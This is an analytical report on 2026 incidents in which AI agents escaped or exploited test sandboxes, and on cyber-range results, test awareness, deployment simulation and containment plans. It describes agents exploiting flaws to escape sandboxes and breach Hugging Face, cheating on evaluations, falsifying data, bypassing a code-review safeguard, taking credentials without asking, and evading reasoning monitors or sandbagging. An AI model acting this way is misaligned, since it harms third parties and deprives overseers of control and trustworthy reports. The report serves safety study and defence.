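The two camps agree about how agents behave. Peña called them "relentless", and AISI's July figures support this. Axios reports that every model AISI tested on its cybersecurity evaluations sometimes tried to cheat by taking an action that was out of scope or explicitly prohibited. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Most cheating is far less serious than an escape, but at those rates a large set of tests will include many runs in which an agent tries to get around the rules.

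In early April, before the incidents, Anthropic's security team had reached a similar conclusion about its own company. It decided that "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses", and Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. The team was worried about outside attackers and the growing use of agents throughout the company, not test sandboxes in particular. Still, the people responsible for defending a leading developer didn't think ordinary maintenance would keep up.

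### What the summer's incidents can settle

Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told Scientific American that people had lumped the incidents together even though they involved different failures. In most of them, the agents did not have to defeat a working barrier. The agents in Irregular's environments used connections that someone had left open, AISI's agents used a connection they had been given, and Kimi K3 used an approved website. As the practitioners say, checking the network settings or approving fewer sites would have prevented much of this, but these cases can't show whether a working barrier would have held.

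OpenAI's agents did have to defeat a barrier, which they did by exploiting previously unreported flaws in the package server. Installing updates promptly would not have helped, because no update existed for those flaws. That supports Cotra's view. However, standard practice limits the damage from unknown flaws by giving each user a separate login and restricting what a compromised machine can reach. OpenAI let many runs share a login and gave the server its own route to the internet.

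A second barrier helped on 9 July, when OpenAI's network rules stopped an agent that had already taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox. No comparable barrier protected the package server, which the agent used next.

### Anthropic's review of its own sandboxes

The best published evidence for ordinary isolation comes from the review Anthropic released on 31 August. The company used automated monitors to check transcripts from its recent internal evaluations of unreleased models, including tests unrelated to security. It was looking for misconfigurations and for sandbox escapes, in which a model exploits a flaw to reach systems it should be walled off from. In evaluations run inside its sandbox tooling, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise of anything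 outside the sandbox.

The result suggests that a sandbox can still contain an agent when some of its settings are wrong, but this conclusion holds only if Anthropic's monitors caught any escapes. The company's first automated search in July had missed a group of tests with internet access. The review also left out environments run by other firms, where Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic admitted that for those tests it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

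Misconfigurations deserve attention even when they cause no harm. *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* describes a benchmark that AISI built to measure whether agents can break out of containers. When told to try, advanced models often escaped through common misconfigurations, though none solved the hardest scenarios at the time. Anthropic evidently doesn't regard its own clean result as final, since it has moved its high-risk security tests to stronger isolation.

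### Zero Energy, a network without a planted weakness

AISI published the clearest evidence of growing skill on 1 December. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder cyber ranges, and Zero Energy is the hardest so far. It has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, 2026) explains that the range is meant to test whether a model can find and exploit an attack path on its own in a network whose design security experts have reviewed.

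The range imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the protections include separate corporate, management and research systems, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on the machines that looks for malicious activity. AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its architecture. Each agent started with network access but no login. AISI gave it one objective, to gain administrative control of the research systems, and no further guidance.

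AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. All 12 runs succeeded. That is a small sample, but if the runs were independent, the true success rate is at least 78%, with 95% confidence. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

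Besides trying known attacks, the agents formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges.

Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a real company with similar defences. No person or AI system was defending the network, so agents that attracted attention faced only automated blocking. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it worked badly inside the range's nested virtual machines. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The range's misconfigured router let agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI had intended that break-in to be part of the attack, so the success rate might be lower on the range as designed.

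Other conditions may have limited the agents' performance. Zorz reports that AISI thinks larger budgets, better software around the model or human guidance could all improve the results.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

Zero Energy is also relevant to how OpenAI classifies its models. Under the company's safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for Astra, which was still in development and had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High".

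OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical when it launched the model in November. Constantin reports that AISI said its results support that rating for both Astra models. The support is strongest for the second route, because the agents received only an objective and the target was hardened. But a test on one simulated network can't show what a model would do against many real critical systems.

The rating matters for containment because kernels and virtualisation software are hardened systems too. A developer that believes its model is at the Critical level can't rule out that the model will find an unknown flaw in the software containing it.

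### Attacking a range and leaving a sandbox

Zero Energy doesn't show that either Astra model could escape from a well-built sandbox. In a range, the agent has permission to attack and can choose among many machines and services, any of which might have a weakness. An agent trying to leave a sandbox has far fewer targets, typically a kernel or some virtualisation software and a few permitted network connections. Much of the knowledge needed to take over a company's Windows systems wouldn't help it escape.

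An agent that can study unfamiliar software in a range, find an unintended weakness and build a tool to exploit it has much of what it would need to escape a sandbox. The skills overlap most when the sandbox depends on other services, as OpenAI's did. An agent might also encounter a package server in a range. Once OpenAI's agents got past theirs, they used stolen credentials to move through Hugging Face's systems, much as they would in a range. Zero Energy is therefore better evidence of how far an agent could get after leaving a sandbox than of whether it could leave.

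A model that fails a hard range may still be hard to contain. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on it. Most of the others ran on OpenAI's internal research model, and the agents had days to work and hundreds of other agents to help them. Even so, Sol's failure in the range would have been a poor reason for a tester to feel safe.

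The lack of defenders limits the result, because testers can stop a run and the median attack took 15 hours, which gives them plenty of time. But OpenAI was slow to respond on 19 July, taking about five and a half hours from the alert to the first shutdowns, slightly longer than GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

AISI spent five months building the range, with specialist help and an outside review of its architecture, but it still contained the router misconfiguration, which agents could use. The practitioners are right that errors like this are ordinary, but that is also a problem for their argument, because competent people following good practice will keep making some errors, and a more skilled agent will find more of them.

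### Why a sandbox that held may fail with the next model

If a model completes 1,000 independent runs without escaping, testers can be 95% confident that its escape rate under those conditions is below about 0.3%. That bound applies to one model in one environment. It is weak evidence about a model with different abilities, and may not hold even for the same model with a much larger budget.

Skill can also grow steadily while results change abruptly. Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on challenges that use real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Zero Energy, Sol never succeeded, while Astra succeeded in every completed run.

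One likely reason is that breaking into a network takes many steps, and an agent that fails at any of them doesn't reach the end. If an attack has ten independent steps, an agent with a 60% chance of success at each step would complete it about 0.6% of the time, while an agent with a 95% chance would complete it about 60% of the time. Escaping a sandbox with several layers also takes several steps, so testers could see almost no escapes from one model and frequent escapes from its successor without having changed the environment.

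A clean record can also mean that no agent tried to escape. In AISI's 122 runs in July, no agent tried to break out of its virtual machine, so those runs are weak evidence that the machines would have withstood an attack.

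## Do test results show how an agent will behave in real use?

A test environment that no agent escapes can still mislead the people deciding whether to release the model. They watch the agent in a limited number of prepared situations and infer how it will act in the many more it will meet in use.

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 test tasks without attacking a stranger's computer. That is a good reason to expect the same after release only if three conditions hold. Some of the tasks must have given the agent a reason to attack one, as real work sometimes will. The scoring must have been able to detect an attack. And the agent must not have held back because it recognised that it was being tested. In 2026, tests of leading models fell short on all three conditions.

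### Situations that nobody had tested

Anthropic audits its models before release with the same kind of automated auditor that it later used to simulate the incidents. The audits did not reveal such severe misalignment, although earlier tests had found milder forms of the same faults. In a business test, for example, Claude Fable 5 called price fixing unethical, then justified it to itself and did it anyway.

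The gap was in the choice of scenarios. Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope. Neither feature is unusual, but an audit can cover each one separately and still miss what happens when they occur together. The number of combinations also grows quickly, and if a task may or may not have each of 20 features, there are more than a million possible kinds of task.

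Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5 shows how much its older tests could miss. The version it released scored slightly worse on alignment than the other, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen before, and the score was about as good as that of the earlier Mythos Preview. But Mythos 5 did clearly worse than Mythos Preview on the test for biased reasoning that Anthropic built after the incidents, averaging about 4 compared with 2.4.

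Developers have since added tests for the situations that surprised them. Anthropic now includes a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution, and is adapting its audits to cover groups of agents and runs of thousands of turns. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that uses the hardest problems in ExploitGym, the benchmark behind the July attack. OpenAI planted a second flag in infrastructure outside the task, where an agent could reach it only through a substantial break-in. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that infrastructure in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs.

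OpenAI says it penalised cheating in other tasks during training but did not build exercises to match this test. Astra's result therefore suggests that the training carried over to an unfamiliar opportunity to misbehave. OpenAI also warns that the test used only two planted services, both in unusually hard hacking tasks, so it is limited evidence of how Astra would behave in other kinds of work.

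OpenAI wrote this test in response to the attack. Sol's result would have been hard to ignore if the company had run the test before July, but a test modelled on a past incident may not reveal what an agent will do wrong in future. Anthropic thinks its own audits probably still have other gaps.

### A score that cheating can raise

On 26 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, METR (2026) reported that it could not reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities because the model cheated so often. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

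METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. Sol did this more than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to learn about tests it was not supposed to see. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats such runs:

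| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Counting a cheating run as a failure can understate the agent's skill, because the agent might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the agent with work it didn't do. Leaving these runs out removes several of the long tasks, which are the most informative for a capable model. METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, and judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That is probably right, but cheating could have inflated those other scores too.

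METR learned more about Sol's conduct than about its skill. Sol had cheated in METR's tasks to pass without doing the work. In July, agents, some of them running on Sol, attacked Hugging Face for much the same reason. Testers had seen the tendency beforehand but had not foreseen how far agents would take it when they had days to work and could help one another.

METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had caught several incidents by monitoring its internal use of Sol, which suggested to METR that monitoring would also catch worse tendencies. But OpenAI was not using its reasoning monitors on the tests that led to the July attack, so METR's reassurance did not apply to those tests. METR also said it might worry more about a later model with fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to evade detection.

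### Agents that recognise a test

AISI tested how much an agent could learn about its test environment. It put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox with no outside network access, allowing only internal connections to language models. AISI then told the agent to find out as much as it could about how and why it was there. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred the full name of the employee running it, and worked out which cloud provider and hardware it was on. From a list of over a thousand model names, it reconstructed an accurate timeline of part of the institute's research. It also concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation.

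AISI hid more information after each round, but the agent kept finding new ways to recover it. The agent had been told to look, so the study shows what an agent can discover, not how often one would try without being told to. But agents in security tests explore their surroundings as part of the task.

Models can often tell from the task alone that they are being tested. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test (413 did) or from real use (333 did). Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models would pick out the test about 76% of the time and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's older ones, and all of them predate Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

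Writing style may explain part of this, because every model tended to judge transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, whatever the task. The real transcripts also came mostly from public collections, which may not resemble a developer's actual traffic. The researchers asked the question directly, so they measured whether models can recognise a test, not whether models think about it unprompted or act on it.

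Li and colleagues cite separate evidence that recognising a test affects how a model behaves. When researchers altered the internal signals linked to this recognition, the models' safety-related behaviour changed.

Current models also mention being tested without being prompted to. Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage before its release, and OpenAI includes the results in its system card. Astra's written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. GPT-5.5, an older model, did so in 28% of samples at the lower of these two settings. Transformer points out that Astra puts less of its thinking into words than its predecessors, so it may think about being tested more often than these figures show.

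Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in those tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment, because the testing period was short and Astra often recognised the tests. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100.

Bad results can be just as hard to interpret. AISI gave Astra simulated security exercises in which internet access appeared to be available by accident. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra took malicious actions, such as planting code in a stranger's project, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, the number fell to 2 of 500. Astra often wrote that the environment might be simulated, and AISI did not yet know whether this affected Astra's behavior.

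Testers can't excuse an attack on a simulated stranger unless they know that the model can reliably tell simulated strangers from real ones. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, this behaviour poses little risk to its users. But Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation when it published malicious software there.

### How isolation adds to the problem

Testers make an environment safer by cutting off the internet, inventing companies and people, and using software to imitate replies from the outside world. Each step makes the environment less like a customer's, where an agent may use a real email account and live websites and work with colleagues who reply. Each also gives the agent another sign that it is in a test. Removing these signs doesn't always hide the test, because an empty environment can look like a test too.

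A developer that responds to the summer's incidents only by tightening isolation may therefore get cleaner results but know less about its model. This is another reason to give some tests live internet access.

A live internet connection would not by itself make test results a reliable guide to real use, however, because the task has to be realistic too. About three-quarters of the test transcripts that Li and colleagues used were chat exchanges, many of them short questions and answers, and models recognised tests well in the collection as a whole. The wording of a benchmark question can reveal that it is a test even when there is no sandbox. Mythos 5 also failed to recognise its surroundings as real even when it was connected to the real internet.

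### Replaying real work with a new model

Developers can make a test resemble real use by building it from real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations with a released model, removes identifying information, and cuts each one off after a user message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. Automated graders count how often the replies contain various kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool, and OpenAI uses that rate to forecast how often the new model will behave that way after release. It can then check the forecast against real traffic.

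The study tried the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost 100% of traditional tests such as programming benchmarks. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, which would mean forecasting about 15 or 7 cases per 100,000 replies for a behaviour that occurs in 10.

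*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports mixed results for simulation. It compares simulation with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts on behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. In the 13 cases where both methods could be compared, simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 and the difficult prompts in 7. But across all 20 behaviours tracked for GPT-5.4, simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that the new model would behave like the old one.

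This is less serious than it sounds, because many of the rates had hardly changed, and "same as last time" is a good guess when little changes. Developers most need a forecast when a new model behaves differently, and the simulation did better in those cases. Still, one forecast was 21 times too low. It was for how often a model would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they expect to be easier to correct for than changes in what users ask for.

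Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. The main study left out Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and traffic from businesses and from developers who build on its models. An agent's next step depends on replies from files, programs and websites that may have changed since the original run, and sending its commands to live systems could be dangerous. OpenAI therefore has a second model imitate the replies. At first, a judge shown a real run and a simulated one picked the simulation as real only 11.6% of the time. After OpenAI gave the second model more information, including the original code and records of past replies, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

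That is encouraging for anyone who wants to test an agent on realistic work without letting it reach anyone. The results for Astra were more mixed. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and the judge picked Astra's simulated runs as real 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic.

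Astra received 34 flags for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, and Sol received 73. The gap widened slightly when OpenAI left out tasks in which either model had mentioned a test. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved better only because it recognised it was being tested, though the comparison can't rule out cases where a model recognised a test without writing that down.

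The flagged cases resemble the summer's incidents on a much smaller scale. While investigating duplicate notifications, Astra took a service's secret credential without asking and used it to read Slack messages. In another task, it rewrote a safeguard that had stopped it from releasing unreviewed code. Agents evidently bypass obstacles in ordinary office work too, but the exact rate is uncertain. Sol's 73 flags amount to 0.13% of tasks, about half the 0.25% that Transformer cites from OpenAI's earlier system card for the same model. OpenAI had widened its categories of misbehaviour between the two measurements, which should, if anything, have raised the rate. The choice of tasks and the simulation itself therefore probably affect the rate a good deal.

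Replaying past work also has limits that better imitation can't fix. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and at that rate a billion messages would still contain 5,000 cases. Past conversations can't include the new jobs people will give a more capable model. The simulation replays only the final turn of each task, whereas the July attack grew over several days as agents learned from one another. OpenAI presents the method as an addition to tests that deliberately provoke bad behaviour, which are still necessary for rare, severe failures.

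### Watching the agent after release

Once a model is in use, its developer can observe real behaviour instead of inferring it from tests. OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, and its monitor reads the model's reasoning as well as its actions. Monitoring can catch problems in situations that testers didn't anticipate. It can also expose a model that behaves well only in tests, provided the model doesn't hide its conduct from the monitor.

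Astra may be better than earlier models at hiding misbehavior. OpenAI found that it was less likely than Sol to write incriminating things in its reasoning. When told to, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. These results mostly come from tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring, so they show that it can do so but not that it tends to.

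OpenAI expects highly destructive acts to be recognizable from the model's actions alone. Deliberate underperformance is harder to spot because it can look like an honest mistake. It would also undermine the capability tests that developers use to decide how much containment a model needs. Monitoring that begins after release comes too late to inform that decision.

Monitoring doesn't settle METR's worry about a model with few visible faults either, since fewer alerts could mean that the model is behaving better or that it has become better at evading detection. METR considers it "impossible to validate" through traditional pre-release testing which explanation is correct, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

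## What stronger containment has been proposed and adopted, and what does it cost?

Testers need further protections around the agent if a sandbox may fail against the next model and good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use. AISI (4 August 2026), OpenAI (26 August) and Anthropic (31 August) have published plans for these protections. The table shows how far each measure had got when the organisation published its plan.

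| Purpose | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing routes to the internet | In force for high-risk work, under way elsewhere | In force as the default for cybersecurity tests | Under way |
| Stronger isolation | In force for high-risk work, under way for supporting services | In force for high-risk cybersecurity tests | Virtual machines already in use |
| Scope instructions | A condition for restarting paused work, details unpublished | In force | Checks on task design under way |
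| Live monitoring | In force for the most capable models, still expanding | In force | Under way |
| Fast shutdown | Rules for staff in force, company-wide tool under way | In force, automatic | Under way, as part of live monitoring |

AISI reported on 1 October that its network controls and live monitoring were in place.

### Closing routes to the internet

The agents in Irregular's environments had a direct connection that nobody had meant to leave open. In response, Anthropic set a default for cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, which it follows and asks outside evaluators to follow. The environment may connect only to the model's API, the interface through which software exchanges text with the model, and the API keys stay outside the environment. Evaluators check this configuration before each evaluation. Anthropic believes, very likely correctly, that its four incidents would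 not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cut live web access for its internal evaluations in October.

OpenAI had already denied its agents a direct internet connection, but they got around this by going through the package server. OpenAI blocked access to that server on 20 July and later removed the server from its research platform. High-risk work now has no permitted route to the internet, direct or through another machine, except a cached service for workflows that need one. For the rest of its research, OpenAI is limiting outbound traffic to approved destinations. It is also adding controls to stop a compromised machine from changing its own network boundary or opening a new route out.

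The cached service may be a weak spot. Agents misused OpenAI's web cache in May, and the company still allows live pages to be fetched through such a service for some research, though only case by case and under the same security controls.

Anthropic began making similar changes to its own systems in April. It set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and retired some shared internal services. Both changes would make a breach like OpenAI's harder, but they could not protect anyone from the agents in Irregular's environments, which Anthropic did not run.

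### A second layer of isolation

On 9 July two of OpenAI's agents separately took over the virtual machine around their sandbox, and on 19 July agents took over the machine that hosted the package server. OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted code to run in virtual machines, with network rules both at the sandbox and in the wider cluster's infrastructure, so an agent that got past the sandbox's rules would still be subject to the cluster's.

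OpenAI designed this assuming that any single program, service or machine could be compromised through a previously unknown flaw, as the package server was in July. But when it published its plan, OpenAI was still isolating, restricting or replacing supporting services like that one.

Anthropic moved its high-risk internal cybersecurity tests to what it calls "more robust isolation", but did not describe it. It learned the need for this from OpenAI's disclosure, since none of the agents in its own incidents had needed to break out of a sealed environment. Both companies also use models to search their environments for weaknesses.

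### Telling the agent where to stop

Anthropic asks evaluators to state in every prompt which targets, actions and network connections are allowed and which are not. This responds to the four incidents in Irregular's environments, where the prompts set no scope, and to the AISI incident, where nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. Of the measures, it takes the fewest resources, and replays of both sets of incidents suggest that it prevents many attacks but not all.

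OpenAI's conditions for restarting paused work include prompts. Stating the scope more clearly would probably have helped OpenAI less, because its July prompt already ruled out other methods.

Some of AISI's prompts had led the agent to conclude wrongly that its task had no permitted solution, so AISI added checks that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route.

### Monitors that can interrupt a run

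Before July, OpenAI closely watched only what it considered its highest-risk work. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that closely watching agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring".

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new monitoring system that works in stages. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff at any hour. OpenAI requires this system whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol undergoes reinforcement learning or tests that involve tools.

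Anthropic's live monitor acts sooner, blocking an action before it runs if it detects an agent trying to escape, probing its surroundings aggressively or unexpectedly getting online. It also ends the task and alerts a person. Early blocking matters most when the agent can reach people outside the test.

Developers can't reuse their products' anti-hacking filters in security tests, because the filters would block the hacking that the tests require. When Anthropic ran its own product filters on the records of three incidents, they flagged more than 40% of the steps in each, including many from before the agent got online. A security test therefore needs a monitor that distinguishes allowed targets from forbidden ones.

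Developers have also tested their newer monitors on records of the summer's incidents. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, but one of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that models of Astra's class could evade OpenAI's monitoring of their written reasoning "under adversarial conditions". Monitoring is therefore not strong enough to replace isolation.

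### Stopping the agents quickly

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. In the most serious cases, staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 27 June the run continued, which was the default at the time.

An hour would have made a large difference on 19 July, because the agents read OpenAI's stored secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the first alert.

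A quick decision helps only if staff can find everything that needs stopping. In July OpenAI overlooked one version of its internal research model for six days. It is developing a company-wide tool to find and halt tests by type of work, agent or task, and a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert. Neither was finished in late August. AISI had announced no such tool but ended all its runs within an hour, though it had far fewer to stop than OpenAI.

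### Why the layers must fail independently

These plans all rely on defence in depth, which uses several independent protections so that if one fails, the others still contain the agent. If two layers each fail once in 100 attempts, and their failures are unrelated, they fail together once in 10,000. OpenAI argues that agents make this approach more important because they search quickly and thoroughly enough to find a single misconfiguration in an otherwise sound environment.

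The calculation underestimates the risk when both layers depend on the same thing. Suppose that half of each layer's failures come from one shared cause, such as a stolen administrator password that opens both. The two layers then fail together about once in 200 attempts, which is 50 times as often as if their failures were independent. Adding a third layer that relies on the same password would hardly help.

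OpenAI's environment had such shared weaknesses in July. The package server offered a way around both the virtual machines and the network rules. On 19 July a single break-in gave agents access to OpenAI's systems and to credentials for the tool that monitored them.

Safeguards can also share a weakness by relying on the same people. A second alarm on 27 June would probably have gone to the same responders. Similarly, a monitor that accepts the agent's own account of events is not an independent check.

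Repeated attempts also make an escape more likely. If 1,200 agents each tried ten times to get through layers that fail together once in 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one escape would be about 70%. After the first escape, further escapes would become more likely, because agents that can communicate share what they find, as they did in July.

Both companies are trying to remove some of these shared weaknesses. OpenAI is removing vulnerable shared services and reducing standing privileges, which is access that an account keeps even when it doesn't need it. Anthropic has cut the number of accounts with standing access to its most sensitive systems and requires internal services to verify each other's identity. Neither company's plan lists the administrators and services its layers still share, so outsiders can't tell how independent the layers are.

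### Money, time and slower research

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors, although the figure varies a lot between kinds of work. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's Zero Energy range cost $168, so monitoring at that rate would add only about $34. Monitoring everything a leading developer runs in training and testing at the same rate would cost a very large sum.

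Engineering work and delays are probably a greater burden. OpenAI says the work on its research environments "has incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no amount. At Anthropic, the effort that began in April pulled researchers off model training and reassigned product engineers, and product teams paused most new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work. Most teams had met them by early summer. Yet the effort overlooked evaluations, so a developer can put a lot of work into containment and still neglect the environments its agents escape from.

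A monitor that ends runs automatically will also end some because of false alarms. An agent in a long security exercise may take 2,000 actions. If the monitor wrongly flags one action in 10,000, it will end about 18% of such runs unnecessarily, and the tester will have to repeat them or do without the results.

Monitoring agents during training also carries a risk. If an agent loses its reward whenever the monitor stops it, training may favour agents that misbehave without being noticed. Anthropic modified the training version of its monitor to avoid encouraging this.

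### Less realistic tests

Irregular's argument that real attackers have internet access applies to most of these restrictions. AISI says it wants its new controls to preserve the realism its tests need. Stronger isolation can also rule out some tests, such as those on METR's platform that need a graphics processor.

A monitor that ends a run early also prevents testers from seeing what the agent would have done next. If a monitor had stopped Mythos 5 as soon as it got online, nobody would have downloaded its malicious package, but Anthropic would not have learned how far the model would go to get the package published. Testers can simulate the rest of the run, although newer models often recognise simulations. Testers must also decide how to score a run that the monitor ended, much as METR had to decide how to count the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated.

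These losses matter less when a test doesn't need the internet. Cutting the connection has little effect on an agent that has to exploit a flaw in a program on its own machine, provided its tools are already installed. The loss is much greater in tests of how agents use the web.

### The burden on outside evaluators

Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to its rules. The rules apply in full to evaluators that run cybersecurity tests with their own harnesses, sandboxes or agents. Those evaluators need a hardened sandbox, checks before each evaluation, tasks they know are solvable, a written scope and a monitor that runs throughout. A large company can give each of these to a separate team, but a group of five or six people would have to take the time from its research.

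The rules are easier to follow because they have the monitor end the exercise automatically, as well as alert a person, when the agent leaves its scope. Otherwise someone would have to be on duty throughout runs that can last more than a day, and round-the-clock staffing takes more than four full-time employees.

Time may be scarcer than money. Outside evaluators such as Irregular and Apollo Research may have only two or three days for their tests. Anthropic wants evaluators to try out their environments at length beforehand with the model they are about to test, which requires the developer to give them the model earlier.

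Outside evaluators also can't apply some protections themselves. The early stage of OpenAI's monitoring inspects activity inside the model, which API users normally can't see, so outside evaluators depend on the developer for that part.

An evaluator that works for several developers may have to follow several sets of rules. In August OpenAI said it would give outside testers its own recommended security controls for higher-risk work. A common set of rules would save effort, and small groups can already use shared software such as AISI's Inspect instead of building their own sandbox. Anthropic's rules don't apply to customers who use models with safeguards on, so many researchers who study released models won't have to change anything. But if the rules cause small evaluators to stop testing unreleased models, developers will check more of their own work.

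### Waiting until containment is ready

Testers can also refuse to run a test until they can contain it. All three organisations did this in the summer of 2026, after their incidents.

Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July. By 31 August, it had resumed them under the new rules, along with those run by outside evaluators. It also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Most were running again by the end of August, but some were still waiting for a manual review or a better monitor. AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity evaluations and was resuming most of its work by the start of October.

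OpenAI's pause covered more kinds of work. Immediately after the incident, it stopped running its most advanced models on its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored limited code execution, then reviewed the remaining work piece by piece. It also halted reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. On 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many Astra jobs were waiting to move to environments that met the new standard. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work in that move. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company held back some larger training runs for more than two weeks while it set requirements for their environments.

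The length of a pause matters less than what has to change before it ends. OpenAI's first pause began on 5 July and ended two days later, after the company had repaired the flaws it had found, and agents were back on the internet within a day. In August, OpenAI held each piece of Astra work until it had an environment that met the new requirements.

A pause in testing can also make people less safe. If the developer keeps to its release date, customers receive a model whose abilities nobody has properly measured. To avoid this, the developer has to delay the release too, which makes the pause far more expensive and gives the developer a reason to end it early.

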